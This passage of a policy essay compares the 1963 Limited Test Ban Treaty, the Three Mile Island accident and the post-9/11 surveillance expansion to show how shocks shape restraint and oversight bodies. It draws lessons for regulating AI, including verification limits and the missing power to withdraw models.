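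The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, disliked the treaty. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear technology "only through an energetic test program in all environments". On 9 July, six days before the Moscow talks began, their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, told the National Security Council that the chiefs individually considered even a limited ban to be against the national interest. Taylor asked for a review, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, opposed one, and Rusk said the time for it had passed.

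Kennedy could overrule the chiefs on negotiating a treaty but needed two thirds of the Senate to ratify it, and Burr and Montford judge that hostile testimony from them would have killed it. Their support had a price. In August Taylor told senators that the chiefs would back the treaty if the government adopted four safeguards, which Time listed:

- a "comprehensive and aggressive" programme of underground tests
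- modern nuclear laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union cheated
- better means of detecting secret tests

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat influential on defence, got the Armed Services Committee to demand the details in writing. Taylor denied that anyone had pressured the chiefs. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. By then the Defense Department and the AEC were already preparing higher-yield underground tests.

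Only the fourth safeguard had much to do with enforcing the ban. The others protected the weapons programme, and they lasted. According to a US Department of Defense chronology, the chiefs submitted their fifteenth status report on the safeguards in 1977 and complained that support for underground testing and the laboratories was only "marginally adequate". They had turned a concession into a continuing claim on the budget. This is roughly the pattern Higgs's ratchet describes, although here it began with an arms control treaty.

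### Tests and weapons after 1963

The table's yearly test counts come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025), and its warhead counts come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997). Strategic warheads are those on bombers and missiles with the range to strike the other country's homeland.

| Year | US tests | Soviet tests | Soviet strategic warheads |
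|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 256 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 343 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 386 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 449 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 497 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 608 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 782 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 | 885 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 | 1,037 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 | 1,466 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 | 1,713 |
| 1969 | 46 | 19 | 2,036 |

Comparing later testing with 1962 exaggerates the treaty's success, because 1962 was the busiest year of testing in history, as both countries caught up after the moratorium. The four years before the moratorium are a fairer baseline. The United States averaged about 36 tests a year from 1955 to 1958 and about 46 a year from 1964 to 1969. The Soviet average was about 16 in both periods. Roughly two thirds of the two countries' tests came after 1963.

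The treaty did end their atmospheric testing, and with it most of the fallout. Burr and Montford cite a tentative 2001 US government study that found fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. They call the treaty a public health success but conclude that it also contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine.

Norris and Cochran's figures imply that the Soviet Union had about 36 warheads on intercontinental missiles at the end of 1962 and about 1,274 at the end of 1969. The United States had 20 operational Minuteman missiles, its main land-based type, in December 1962 and 1,000 by April 1967. The United States was already far ahead in 1962, when its bombers alone carried about 3,100 nuclear weapons. The whole American stockpile, including short-range weapons, peaked at a little over 31,000 warheads in 1967. The world total kept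 growing until 1986, according to *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013).

### Did the crisis cause restraint, or the build-up?

The evidence that the near-disaster made the two leaders more careful is mainly its timing and their own words. Khrushchev had shown little interest in a test ban since 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, but he wrote to Kennedy about one within two months of the crisis. Goodby reports that historians generally regard the crisis as the main reason. It cannot be the whole reason, because the first post-crisis attempt at a ban failed and both sides had other reasons to want one. Kennedy hoped a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. Khrushchev was breaking with China, and Soviet scientists wanted a treaty. The two sides had nearly agreed on a broader treaty in the spring of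 1960 without a comparable crisis. The 1962 crisis probably brought the treaty forward, perhaps by years, but demand for it already existed.

The opposite view is that Soviet leaders concluded they had backed down because they were weaker, and resolved not to be weaker again. The evidence usually cited is that Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the American negotiator John McCloy soon after the crisis that the Soviet Union would never let itself be caught like this again. The SS-11, as the West called the missile that later made up most of the Soviet land-based force, received official approval in March 1963, five months after the crisis.

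That fits, but the Soviet Union had reasons to build more missiles before October 1962. It had approved the heavier SS-9 that April. Khrushchev had made nuclear weapons central to Soviet policy after the U-2 incident exposed how far behind the country was, and he put shorter-range missiles in Cuba partly to close the gap. The growing Minuteman force gave Soviet planners another reason. Most of the new missiles entered service after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, under leaders more generous to the armed forces. Humiliation in Cuba may well have made the build-up faster or larger, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that a build-up happened.

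The crisis explains even less of the American build-up. Kennedy began enlarging the nuclear forces in 1961, and the first Minuteman went on alert on 27 October 1962, during the crisis.

So a shock involving a rival does not always speed up an arms race, though the restraint here was narrow. The two governments gave up a form of testing they could replace at some extra cost, and they kept the weapons they valued.

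### Why they could agree on this much

The missile crisis made both governments fear a nuclear war that neither wanted, whereas Sputnik had mainly frightened Americans. In formal models of arms races, shared danger of this kind is also a reason to slow down. Fallout was another shared problem, since it drifted across borders no matter who had set off the bomb.

Fear alone had not produced a treaty by January 1963, when the negotiators were still arguing over inspectors. The limited treaty worked because each side could check the other's compliance from outside its territory. An explosion in the air produces radioactive debris, sound waves and electromagnetic signals that instruments can detect from far away, and the CIA thought it could monitor such a ban satisfactorily. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the openness which reassures a rival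 can also reveal weaknesses to it. Khrushchev later admitted in his memoirs that he had feared this, writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

It also helped that only a few governments had to agree. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until the mid-1970s and China until 1980, but neither was strong enough to make the superpowers abandon the treaty. Even the signatories did not comply perfectly, because some of their underground tests leaked radioactive dust. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which Washington and Moscow avoided accusing each other in public.

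Lamberth and Scharre expect military AI to be harder to control because it is a general-purpose technology that many organisations develop, and its capabilities are in software. They suggest that governments could still verify some limits through intrusive inspections, through externally visible features of a weapon, or by restricting computing hardware. A near miss involving AI might frighten Washington and Beijing as badly as the Cuban crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. But training a model leaves no airborne debris for the other side to collect, so an agreement to limit it would probably run into the dispute over inspectors that the 1963 treaty avoided.

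## Three Mile Island, 1979: an accident that strengthened regulation

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, is the clearest case of a shock that favoured restraint. The civilian regulator gained money, staff and legal power, the industry set up a second inspectorate of its own, and the armed forces gained nothing. The danger came from an American electricity company, which American agencies could regulate, unlike the foreign government that posed the danger in 1957 and 1962.

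On 28 March the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, the small amount of radiation that escaped had "no detectable health effects" on workers or the public. People living nearby could not yet know that. The governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave, and well over 100,000 people went.

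### The law of 1974

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, encouraged companies to build reactors, and regulated those reactors. President Nixon proposed splitting it in June 1973. The Arab oil embargo that autumn gave Congress a reason to hurry, since one of the new agencies would do energy research. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. As Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*, the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) opened in January 1975, and ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

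The NRC was four years old at the time of the accident and already had the power to close reactors. Two weeks earlier, it had ordered five to shut down because of an error in calculating whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. Without the 1974 act, the officials deciding how strictly to regulate reactors would have worked for an agency that was also supposed to get more of them built. Congress would probably have spent the year or two after the accident arguing over how to split that agency.

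The separation was less complete in practice than in law. Many of the NRC's staff came from the old commission, and the presidential inquiry into the accident found that some of the old commission's promotional outlook had survived at the NRC.

### What the Kemeny Commission asked for

That inquiry had twelve members, including its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report in October 1979 blamed people and organisations more than equipment. The company had trained its operators badly, and the control room confused them. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor of the same make, and the operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo urging new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

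Kemeny's group wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator answerable to the president, much as the Budget Bureau had insisted for NASA. President Jimmy Carter kept the five commissioners but strengthened the chairman, who would run the agency day to day and act for it in an emergency. In his statement of 7 December, *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Carter, 1979), he accepted "virtually all" of the other recommendations, by his count 44. He moved emergency planning outside the plants to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, promised a new NRC chairman from outside the agency, and told the NRC to place a resident inspector at every reactor more quickly.

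An April 1979 newspaper report, *Carter pledges full investigation*, noted that Carter had proposed resident inspectors more than two years earlier. Fewer than half of the country's commercial reactors had one at the time of the accident, and Three Mile Island did not. This fits Kingdon's theory well, because the proposal was already drafted and the accident created the will to carry it out.

The inquiry did not call for a halt to licensing. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that its report avoided clear answers, and noted that the industry was relieved. The NRC had on its own initiative stopped issuing licences until it could settle new safety criteria. Carter endorsed the pause but wanted it over within six months. Revolution in Iran had disrupted the oil supply, and he pointed out that one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day. "We do not have the luxury of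 abandoning nuclear power," he said. So even an accident that involved no foreign enemy led to a security argument against restraint, which helped to limit that restraint.

### What the regulator gained

The NRC's appropriation rose from $326.6 million in fiscal year 1979 to an estimated $417.4 million in 1980, and the agency requested $468.5 million for 1981. That request would mean a 43 per cent increase in two years, or nearer 15 per cent after inflation, since prices rose by roughly a quarter. The NRC told Congress that the accident was the main influence on its needs, and Congress added 146 positions for 1980 to a staff of nearly 3,000.

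The gain in authority was larger. The House approved the final version of the NRC's authorisation bill by 386 votes to 9, according to Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 951*. The act raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. New rules required every plant to have an approved evacuation plan before it could get a licence. The NRC also used its existing powers to keep Three Mile Island's first reactor shut until 1985, although that reactor was undamaged and had been out of service for refuelling.

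Zegart's theory predicts that an industry will use Congress to cripple its regulator. Electric utilities had little chance to do so here, because the regulator already existed and hardly anyone in Congress wanted to defend the utilities. Wellock and Boyle describe later efforts, in the early 1980s, to dismantle the NRC and the Department of Energy, but both agencies survived.

### The industry's own inspectors

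The inquiry had also told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its board consists mainly of the chief executives of the companies it inspects, but the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies, found that it did not go easy on them.

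INPO sent a team of about 20 to each site for two weeks every two years. A third were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the company under inspection. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

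Poor grades cost utilities money as well as embarrassing them. The mutual company that insures their plants charges less for sites with good grades, and its board would quickly consider dropping a member that left INPO. INPO also kept people who understood the plants by paying industry salaries, which a government inspectorate usually cannot do.

The companies accepted all this because they feared one another's mistakes. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their commitment to the recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others. A second accident at a badly run plant might have forced even well-run plants to close. Most utilities also had a territory to themselves in those years, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked.

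INPO still needed the regulator. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but remained unconvinced that the owner, Philadelphia Electric, would change. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant shut. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several executives lost their jobs. More than two years of pressure from other companies had failed before a public agency closed the plant, although people in the industry remember the episode as the moment INPO acquired its power.

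American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after the accident and more than 90 per cent by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC was tightening its rules over the same years and utilities earn more when their reactors run. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial.

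The arrangement is now under strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. The NRC was cutting back its oversight at the White House's direction, and its chairman justified fewer inspections by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Private inspection, which began as an addition to public inspection, has become a reason to reduce it.

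### The effect on reactor orders

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) shows that reactor orders had collapsed years before Three Mile Island, though Americans often date the end of reactor building to the accident.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
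| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

The oil embargo of 1973 raised energy prices and slowed the economy. Utilities needed fewer power stations than they had planned, and they were also short of money. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* cites a government report that utilities put off about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*, adds that construction costs were already climbing fast and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

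The accident did not change the rate of reactor cancellations, which averaged twelve a year in 1977 and 1978 and again from 1979 to 1982. But the later cancellations were more costly. Before 1980 utilities had cancelled only reactors they had not begun to build, whereas 18 of the 40 they cancelled from 1980 to 1982 were under construction. The accident may have contributed to these costlier cancellations. The licensing pause lasted ten months, and utilities named changing or uncertain regulation as one reason for 37 of the 100 cancellations since 1972, though never as the only one. They cited lower demand for about half.

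The accident probably made it harder for reactor orders to recover, and it raised the cost of finishing some plants. But orders were already declining, and economics explains most of the apparent restraint in the number of reactors. The way the surviving plants had to operate is better evidence of restraint.

### Warheads and submarines

None of this applied to the military. WordDisk's *Energy Research and Development Administration* describes how the 1974 act gave ERDA responsibility for nuclear weapons and naval reactors. The Department of Energy later inherited that responsibility. The NRC could not inspect a warhead factory or close a submarine's reactor.

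The weapons plants went on producing warheads through the 1980s, including new types. In 1985 the government restarted a reactor at Savannah River, South Carolina, that had been idle since 1968, to make more plutonium for weapons. The reactor had no containment building like the one that had held at Three Mile Island. The reason for this production was the arms build-up under Carter and Ronald Reagan. There is no sign that the accident sped up the build-up, but it did not slow it either. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the plants until 1988, and the board can only make recommendations.

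The Navy did have strict safety rules, which it had imposed on itself. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up a certification system called SUBSAFE in 54 days. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office checks compliance. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. The utilities drew on this tradition when they chose a retired admiral, the first captain of a nuclear submarine, to run INPO. A military organisation can evidently be very careful about accidents, though the Navy was careful in order to keep its submarines at sea.

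### Chernobyl, 1986

The explosion at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was far worse and drew an international response. Soviet officials said nothing in public until Swedish instruments had picked up the fallout two days later. By September governments had agreed two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires states to give prompt notice of accidents that could spread radiation across a border, and the other sets out how states can ask for and offer help. Neither lets anyone inspect or close another country's reactor, and notice of an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. Operators went further than governments in one respect by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It lets them share good practice and the lessons of accidents, much as INPO does in America (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place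 on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

### What an AI accident would share

An AI accident could resemble Three Mile Island in two ways that favour restraint. If no foreign state was involved, the government would have nobody to retaliate against or catch up with. The operator would probably be a private company, which the government could discipline without admitting fault itself.

Civilian and military AI would be harder to regulate separately, however. Plutonium for warheads came from government reactors that the NRC did not regulate, so the NRC could be strict with the utilities' reactors without affecting weapons production. But a hospital and a defence ministry can use the same AI model. A rule that delayed the model's release might delay its use by both, which would give defence officials a reason to oppose the rule or ask for an exemption.

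AI companies are also rivals with secrets to keep. The National Commission on the oil spill warned that the same problem could make INPO hard to copy in the oil industry, where companies might not want inspectors from competitors to see their technology. Outside auditors would avoid some of that difficulty, but auditors alone would lack the backing of a regulator, which INPO has in the NRC.

The largest difference is that by March 1979 the United States already had a regulator that could shut down a nuclear plant, which Congress had created more than four years earlier. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a company to withdraw a model. After an AI accident, legislators who wanted a regulator with that power would have to create it while the companies lobbied over its design.

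## September 11, 2001: surveillance powers and the bodies meant to check them

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, a militant Islamist network based in Afghanistan, hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The attack was deliberate misuse of a civilian technology that worked as designed, unlike the reactor that malfunctioned at Three Mile Island. Congress tightened airport screening, but much of the new authority went to agencies that look for dangerous people. Those agencies gained it within weeks, while the main body meant to check them did not have a full membership until 2013 and lost most of its members in 2025.

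### The Patriot Act

Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft bill on 19 September. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more cautious bill, but on the day it was due for a vote, the House leadership replaced it with one closer to what the administration wanted. The final version, the USA PATRIOT Act, passed the House by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, while the anthrax letters were keeping congressional offices closed. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

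The administration could move this fast because much of the bill was old. Officials had asked for several of its main provisions before, and Congress had refused or stalled:

- After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, President Bill Clinton wanted to make it easier to tap every phone a suspect used. Congress refused in 1996 and gave way for criminal cases in 1998. The Patriot Act extended these "roving" wiretaps to intelligence cases.
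- In 2000 Congress removed a clause from a bill on methamphetamine that would have let police search a building and notify the owner later. The Patriot Act allowed such searches.
- The Clinton administration proposed in 2000 to apply the rules for recording dialled phone numbers to e-mail, and the proposal died. It became law in 2001.
- Senator Phil Gramm blocked rules in 2000 that would have made banks check more carefully for laundered money. The Patriot Act imposed similar ones, so a few civilian regulators gained powers too.

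Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits this very well. Congress did reject some of Ashcroft's requests. He wanted to indefinitely detain foreigners he suspected of terrorism, but Congress gave him seven days to charge them or begin deporting them.

Section 215 later became the most disputed part of the act. It amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which had set up a secret court to approve spying inside the United States. Since 1998 the FBI had been able to ask this court for the records of transport companies, hotels, storage firms and car rental firms if it had reason to believe the customer was an agent of a foreign power. Section 215 let the FBI seek "any tangible things" from anyone, without having to link the customer to a foreign power. The FBI had only to state that it wanted the items for an investigation into terrorism or spying, and the recipient of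 an order could not talk about it. In 2006 Congress required the FBI to show that the items were relevant.

Sixteen of the surveillance sections, including 215, had an expiry date of 31 December 2005. The administration wanted no expiry dates. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, and members of both parties on the Judiciary Committee insisted on them, because Congress was legislating in a hurry and wanted the agencies to justify the powers later. The committee had proposed two years, the Senate bill had no limit, and negotiators settled on about four. In March 2006, after a short extension, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent and kept expiry dates only for section 215 and the roving wiretaps.

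### What the NSA did without a statute

On 4 October 2001, three weeks before Congress passed the Patriot Act, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept, without the FISA court's approval, calls and e-mails between the United States and other countries that it suspected were linked to terrorism. The NSA also began collecting phone and internet records in bulk. These showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they had said.

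In March 2004 senior officials at the Justice Department prepared to resign because they thought part of the programme was illegal, and Bush changed it. The New York Times revealed the interceptions in December 2005. By then the government had started finding a legal basis for each part of the programme. The FISA court approved the bulk collection of internet records in 2004 and of phone records in May 2006. Congress authorised the interceptions temporarily in 2007 and then under section 702 of FISA in 2008, almost seven years after the NSA began similar interceptions.

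The government relied on section 215 to collect the phone records. The court renewed its order about every ninety days, according to *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). Hunton Andrews Kurth's *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA's Bulk Collection of Customer Phone Records Is Unlawful* explains that Congress had written the section to let the FBI get business records relevant to a particular investigation. The government argued that nearly everybody's records were relevant because some of them would turn out to matter, an interpretation that a member of Congress reading the section in 2001 could hardly have foreseen.

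### The Homeland Security Department and the intelligence director

A commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had proposed a homeland security agency early in 2001. Bush resisted the idea after the attacks and ran domestic security from a White House office. He reversed himself in June 2002, while Congress was investigating what the FBI and the CIA had missed, and signed the Homeland Security Act that November. The new department combined 22 agencies and about 180,000 employees, including border officers, the Coast Guard and airport screeners, but it did not include the FBI, the CIA or the NSA.

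The department also absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which Carter had made responsible for nuclear emergency planning after Three Mile Island. When the agency performed badly after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many critics blamed its loss of independence and the department's preoccupation with terrorism. A security shock can therefore move a safety institution into a larger, richer organisation that pays less attention to the institution's work.

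The other large reorganisation came from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, which reported in July 2004. It recommended that one official control the budgets and senior appointments of all the intelligence agencies. Officials and commissions had proposed similar changes for decades. But the Defense Department contained the NSA and several other agencies that spent most of the intelligence budget, and its allies in the House held up the bill to create the post until it included a clause protecting the existing departments' authority. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act then passed by 336 votes to 75 in the House and 89 to 2 in the Senate. It created a Director of National Intelligence who could coordinate the agencies but had limited power to move their money or people, and it left the NSA in the Defense Department.

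Zegart argues that existing departments protect their own powers when the government designs a new national security agency, and the Defense Department's supporters did so when the intelligence director's office was designed. Later, in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported repeated staff cuts at the office under an acting director that year.

### The money

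The last intelligence spending total the government published before the attacks was for fiscal year 1998. It published no comparable figure for the years around the attacks, but it now publishes annual totals for the national and military intelligence programmes. The last column of the table adjusts the official figures for consumer price inflation.

| Fiscal year | Intelligence spending ($ billion) | In 2024 prices ($ billion) |
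|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 26.7 | 51 |
| 2010 | 80.1 | 115 |
| 2011 | 78.6 | 110 |
| 2015 | 66.8 | 88 |
| 2024 | 106.3 | 106 |

A decade after the attacks, intelligence spending had roughly doubled in real terms. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq account for part of the increase, though Iraq had no role in the attacks.

Homeland security spending grew faster. The White House budget office counted roughly $17 billion across all departments in 2001, excluding emergency funds, and about $69 billion in 2011, a little over three times as much after inflation. The total includes border control, airport security and disaster preparation, so it is a poor measure of surveillance spending.

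### What the earlier limits had cost

Officials had a serious argument for the expansion, and the best evidence for it concerns information sharing. In 1995 the Justice Department restricted contact between agents gathering intelligence under FISA and prosecutors building criminal cases. It wanted to stop prosecutors from using intelligence warrants to avoid the stricter rules for criminal ones. FBI agents came to treat these procedures as a "wall" and shared far less than the procedures allowed.

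In late August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom the CIA had connected to al-Qaeda, was in the United States. An agent in New York investigating an earlier al-Qaeda bombing wanted to help find him, but headquarters refused because the agent worked on criminal cases. The agent complained in an e-mail that "someday someone will die", and two weeks later Mihdhar helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon. Also that August, FBI agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student they suspected of planning a hijacking. Headquarters thought there was too little evidence to ask the FISA court for permission to search his laptop.

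The Patriot Act removed the legal basis for the wall. But the 9/11 Commission found that the FBI had misunderstood the rules in Mihdhar's case and that the New York agent could have joined the search. In November 2002 the FISA appeals court ruled that the 1978 law had never required the wall. The government could have fixed much of the problem by correcting its own procedures. But agents who feared that breaking a rule would end their careers would probably have trusted a clear statute more than another memorandum. The commission also considered many of the act's provisions uncontroversial updates for digital technology.

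Officials had a weaker case for collecting phone records in bulk. They argued that the programme would have shown Mihdhar calling a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. But the agencies already knew the number in Yemen and could have traced calls to it without collecting everyone else's records.

The argument for intercepting the messages of foreigners abroad is stronger. In 2009 the NSA used section 702 to watch an al-Qaeda e-mail address in Pakistan and found a message from Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702. That figure shows how much the agencies use the law, but not how much of the same information they could have obtained in other ways.

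### A watchdog without members

The 9/11 Commission supported strong powers but thought the government should have to prove that a power "actually materially enhances security" and is properly supervised. It also found that no government office was responsible for protecting civil liberties across all counterterrorism measures, and it asked for a board to do so.

President Bush created a civil liberties board in August 2004, weeks after the 9/11 Commission recommended one. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Hatch 2012) describes it as a group of 20 chaired by the deputy attorney general. Most members were senior lawyers from agencies such as Defense, Justice, the CIA and the NSA, so they would in effect have been reviewing their own employers.

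The Senate's version of the intelligence reform bill would have created a more independent body, a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board of five members, all confirmed by the Senate for six-year terms. The bill the House passed contained no board. The compromise kept the board but let the president dismiss any member at will and required Senate approval only for the chair and vice-chair. The board sat inside the Executive Office of the President and could not issue subpoenas. The intelligence director could refuse its requests for information on national security grounds.

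The board was also slow to start work. Bush's first budget after signing the act included no money for the board, and the administration later requested $750,000, in the same year that the Homeland Security Department's civil rights office asked for $13 million. The members first met in March 2006. In May 2007 one of them, Lanny Davis, resigned because the others had accepted extensive changes that administration officials made to the board's first report to Congress.

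That August Congress made the board an independent agency. Members would serve six-year terms and have to testify if Congress asked, and no more than three could belong to one party. But the old members' terms ended in January 2008 and nobody replaced them. The Senate did not act on Bush's three nominees. President Barack Obama nominated two people in January 2011, too few for a quorum. "For all practical purposes, there is no Board," the Federation of American Scientists wrote later that year. The Senate confirmed four members in August 2012 and the chairman, David Medine, in May 2013.

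Congress gave the board $1.5 million in fiscal year 2010, when the intelligence agencies received $80.1 billion. Congress later took back $1.5 million in unspent funds because the board had not started work. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks, but the independent board did not have all its members until more than eleven years after them.

Even with a full membership, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can only advise. According to PCLOB's *History and Mission*, it can read classified documents and interview any executive branch official, but it has to ask the attorney general to subpoena information from a company.

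### The end of bulk phone records

A month after Medine's confirmation, Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. One was a FISA court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The board could now examine the programme in public and read classified files that the NSA's critics could not.

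The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its findings on the NSA's metadata programme in January 2014. By three votes to two, it concluded that the programme had no valid basis in section 215, raised constitutional concerns, and had "shown only limited value", and it recommended ending the programme. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata* reproduces the board's central finding that it could not identify one threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome" of a counterterrorism investigation.

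Intelligence officials had said that the phone records and section 702 had together helped against 54 terrorist plots or other events. The board tested this claim by studying the dozen cases in which the government said phone records had helped. In one case, the programme had arguably identified an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent several thousand dollars to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI could probably have found him without the programme.

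The two dissenters disagreed with the majority about the law and about how to measure usefulness. They thought it mattered that the records could also show that a foreign plot had no contacts inside the country, and that a tool might still become useful later. That is reasonable for an inexpensive or harmless tool, but it would justify keeping almost any surveillance programme indefinitely. In July 2014 the same board found the core of the section 702 programme lawful and valuable, so it was not simply hostile to surveillance.

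The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could obtain those connected to a number the court had approved. The act also let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy, where before it had usually heard only from the government. Congress might not have acted without the leak, an appeals court ruling against the programme that May, and the expiry of section 215 on 1 June. But the board, unlike the leak, had provided a judgment of the programme's results by people who had seen the secret evidence.

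The NSA shut down even the smaller replacement in 2019, after technical errors gave it records it had no right to collect. The board reported in 2020 that the replacement had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020, along with the authority for roving wiretaps. The Senate passed a renewal with more protections that May, but President Trump threatened to veto it and the House never approved it. The FBI could keep using section 215 in investigations it had already opened. For new ones, the law again covered only the four kinds of company it had covered before October 2001.

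### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 let the NSA and other agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each one. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted general procedures to the FISA court, which could approve them for up to a year. American phone and internet companies then had to hand over the targets' communications. McDaniel puts the number of targets at hundreds of thousands a year.

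The collection also picks up messages from Americans who write to those targets. The FBI could search the results for an American's name without a warrant, and a court opinion released in 2023 described hundreds of thousands of improper searches. In 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement by a vote of 212 to 212, and Congress renewed section 702 for two years without one, though with some other changes (Defense One, 2026).

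The law then expired on 12 June 2026, more because of distrust of the president than because of any new evidence about surveillance. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that Democratic support collapsed after Trump put Bill Pulte, a loyalist who regulated mortgages, temporarily in charge of the intelligence director's office.

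Collection continued after Section 702 expired because the FISA court had approved new procedures in March 2026 and existing orders remain in force after the law ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Sledge gives 17 March 2027 as the orders' last day. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The court probably could not handle that for anything near the present number of targets.

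Supporters of section 702 are trying to restore it before the new Congress meets. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and the new majority is likely to demand more privacy protections. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a Republican senator's plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before that deadline. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to finish by then because he expects "a very different 702" in the new year. Sledge reported on 20 November that Senator Ron Wyden and others would oppose any renewal without major reforms.

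Six days before the expiry, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. A president who took that advice would be conducting surveillance on his own authority, as Bush did in October 2001.

### The board since 2025

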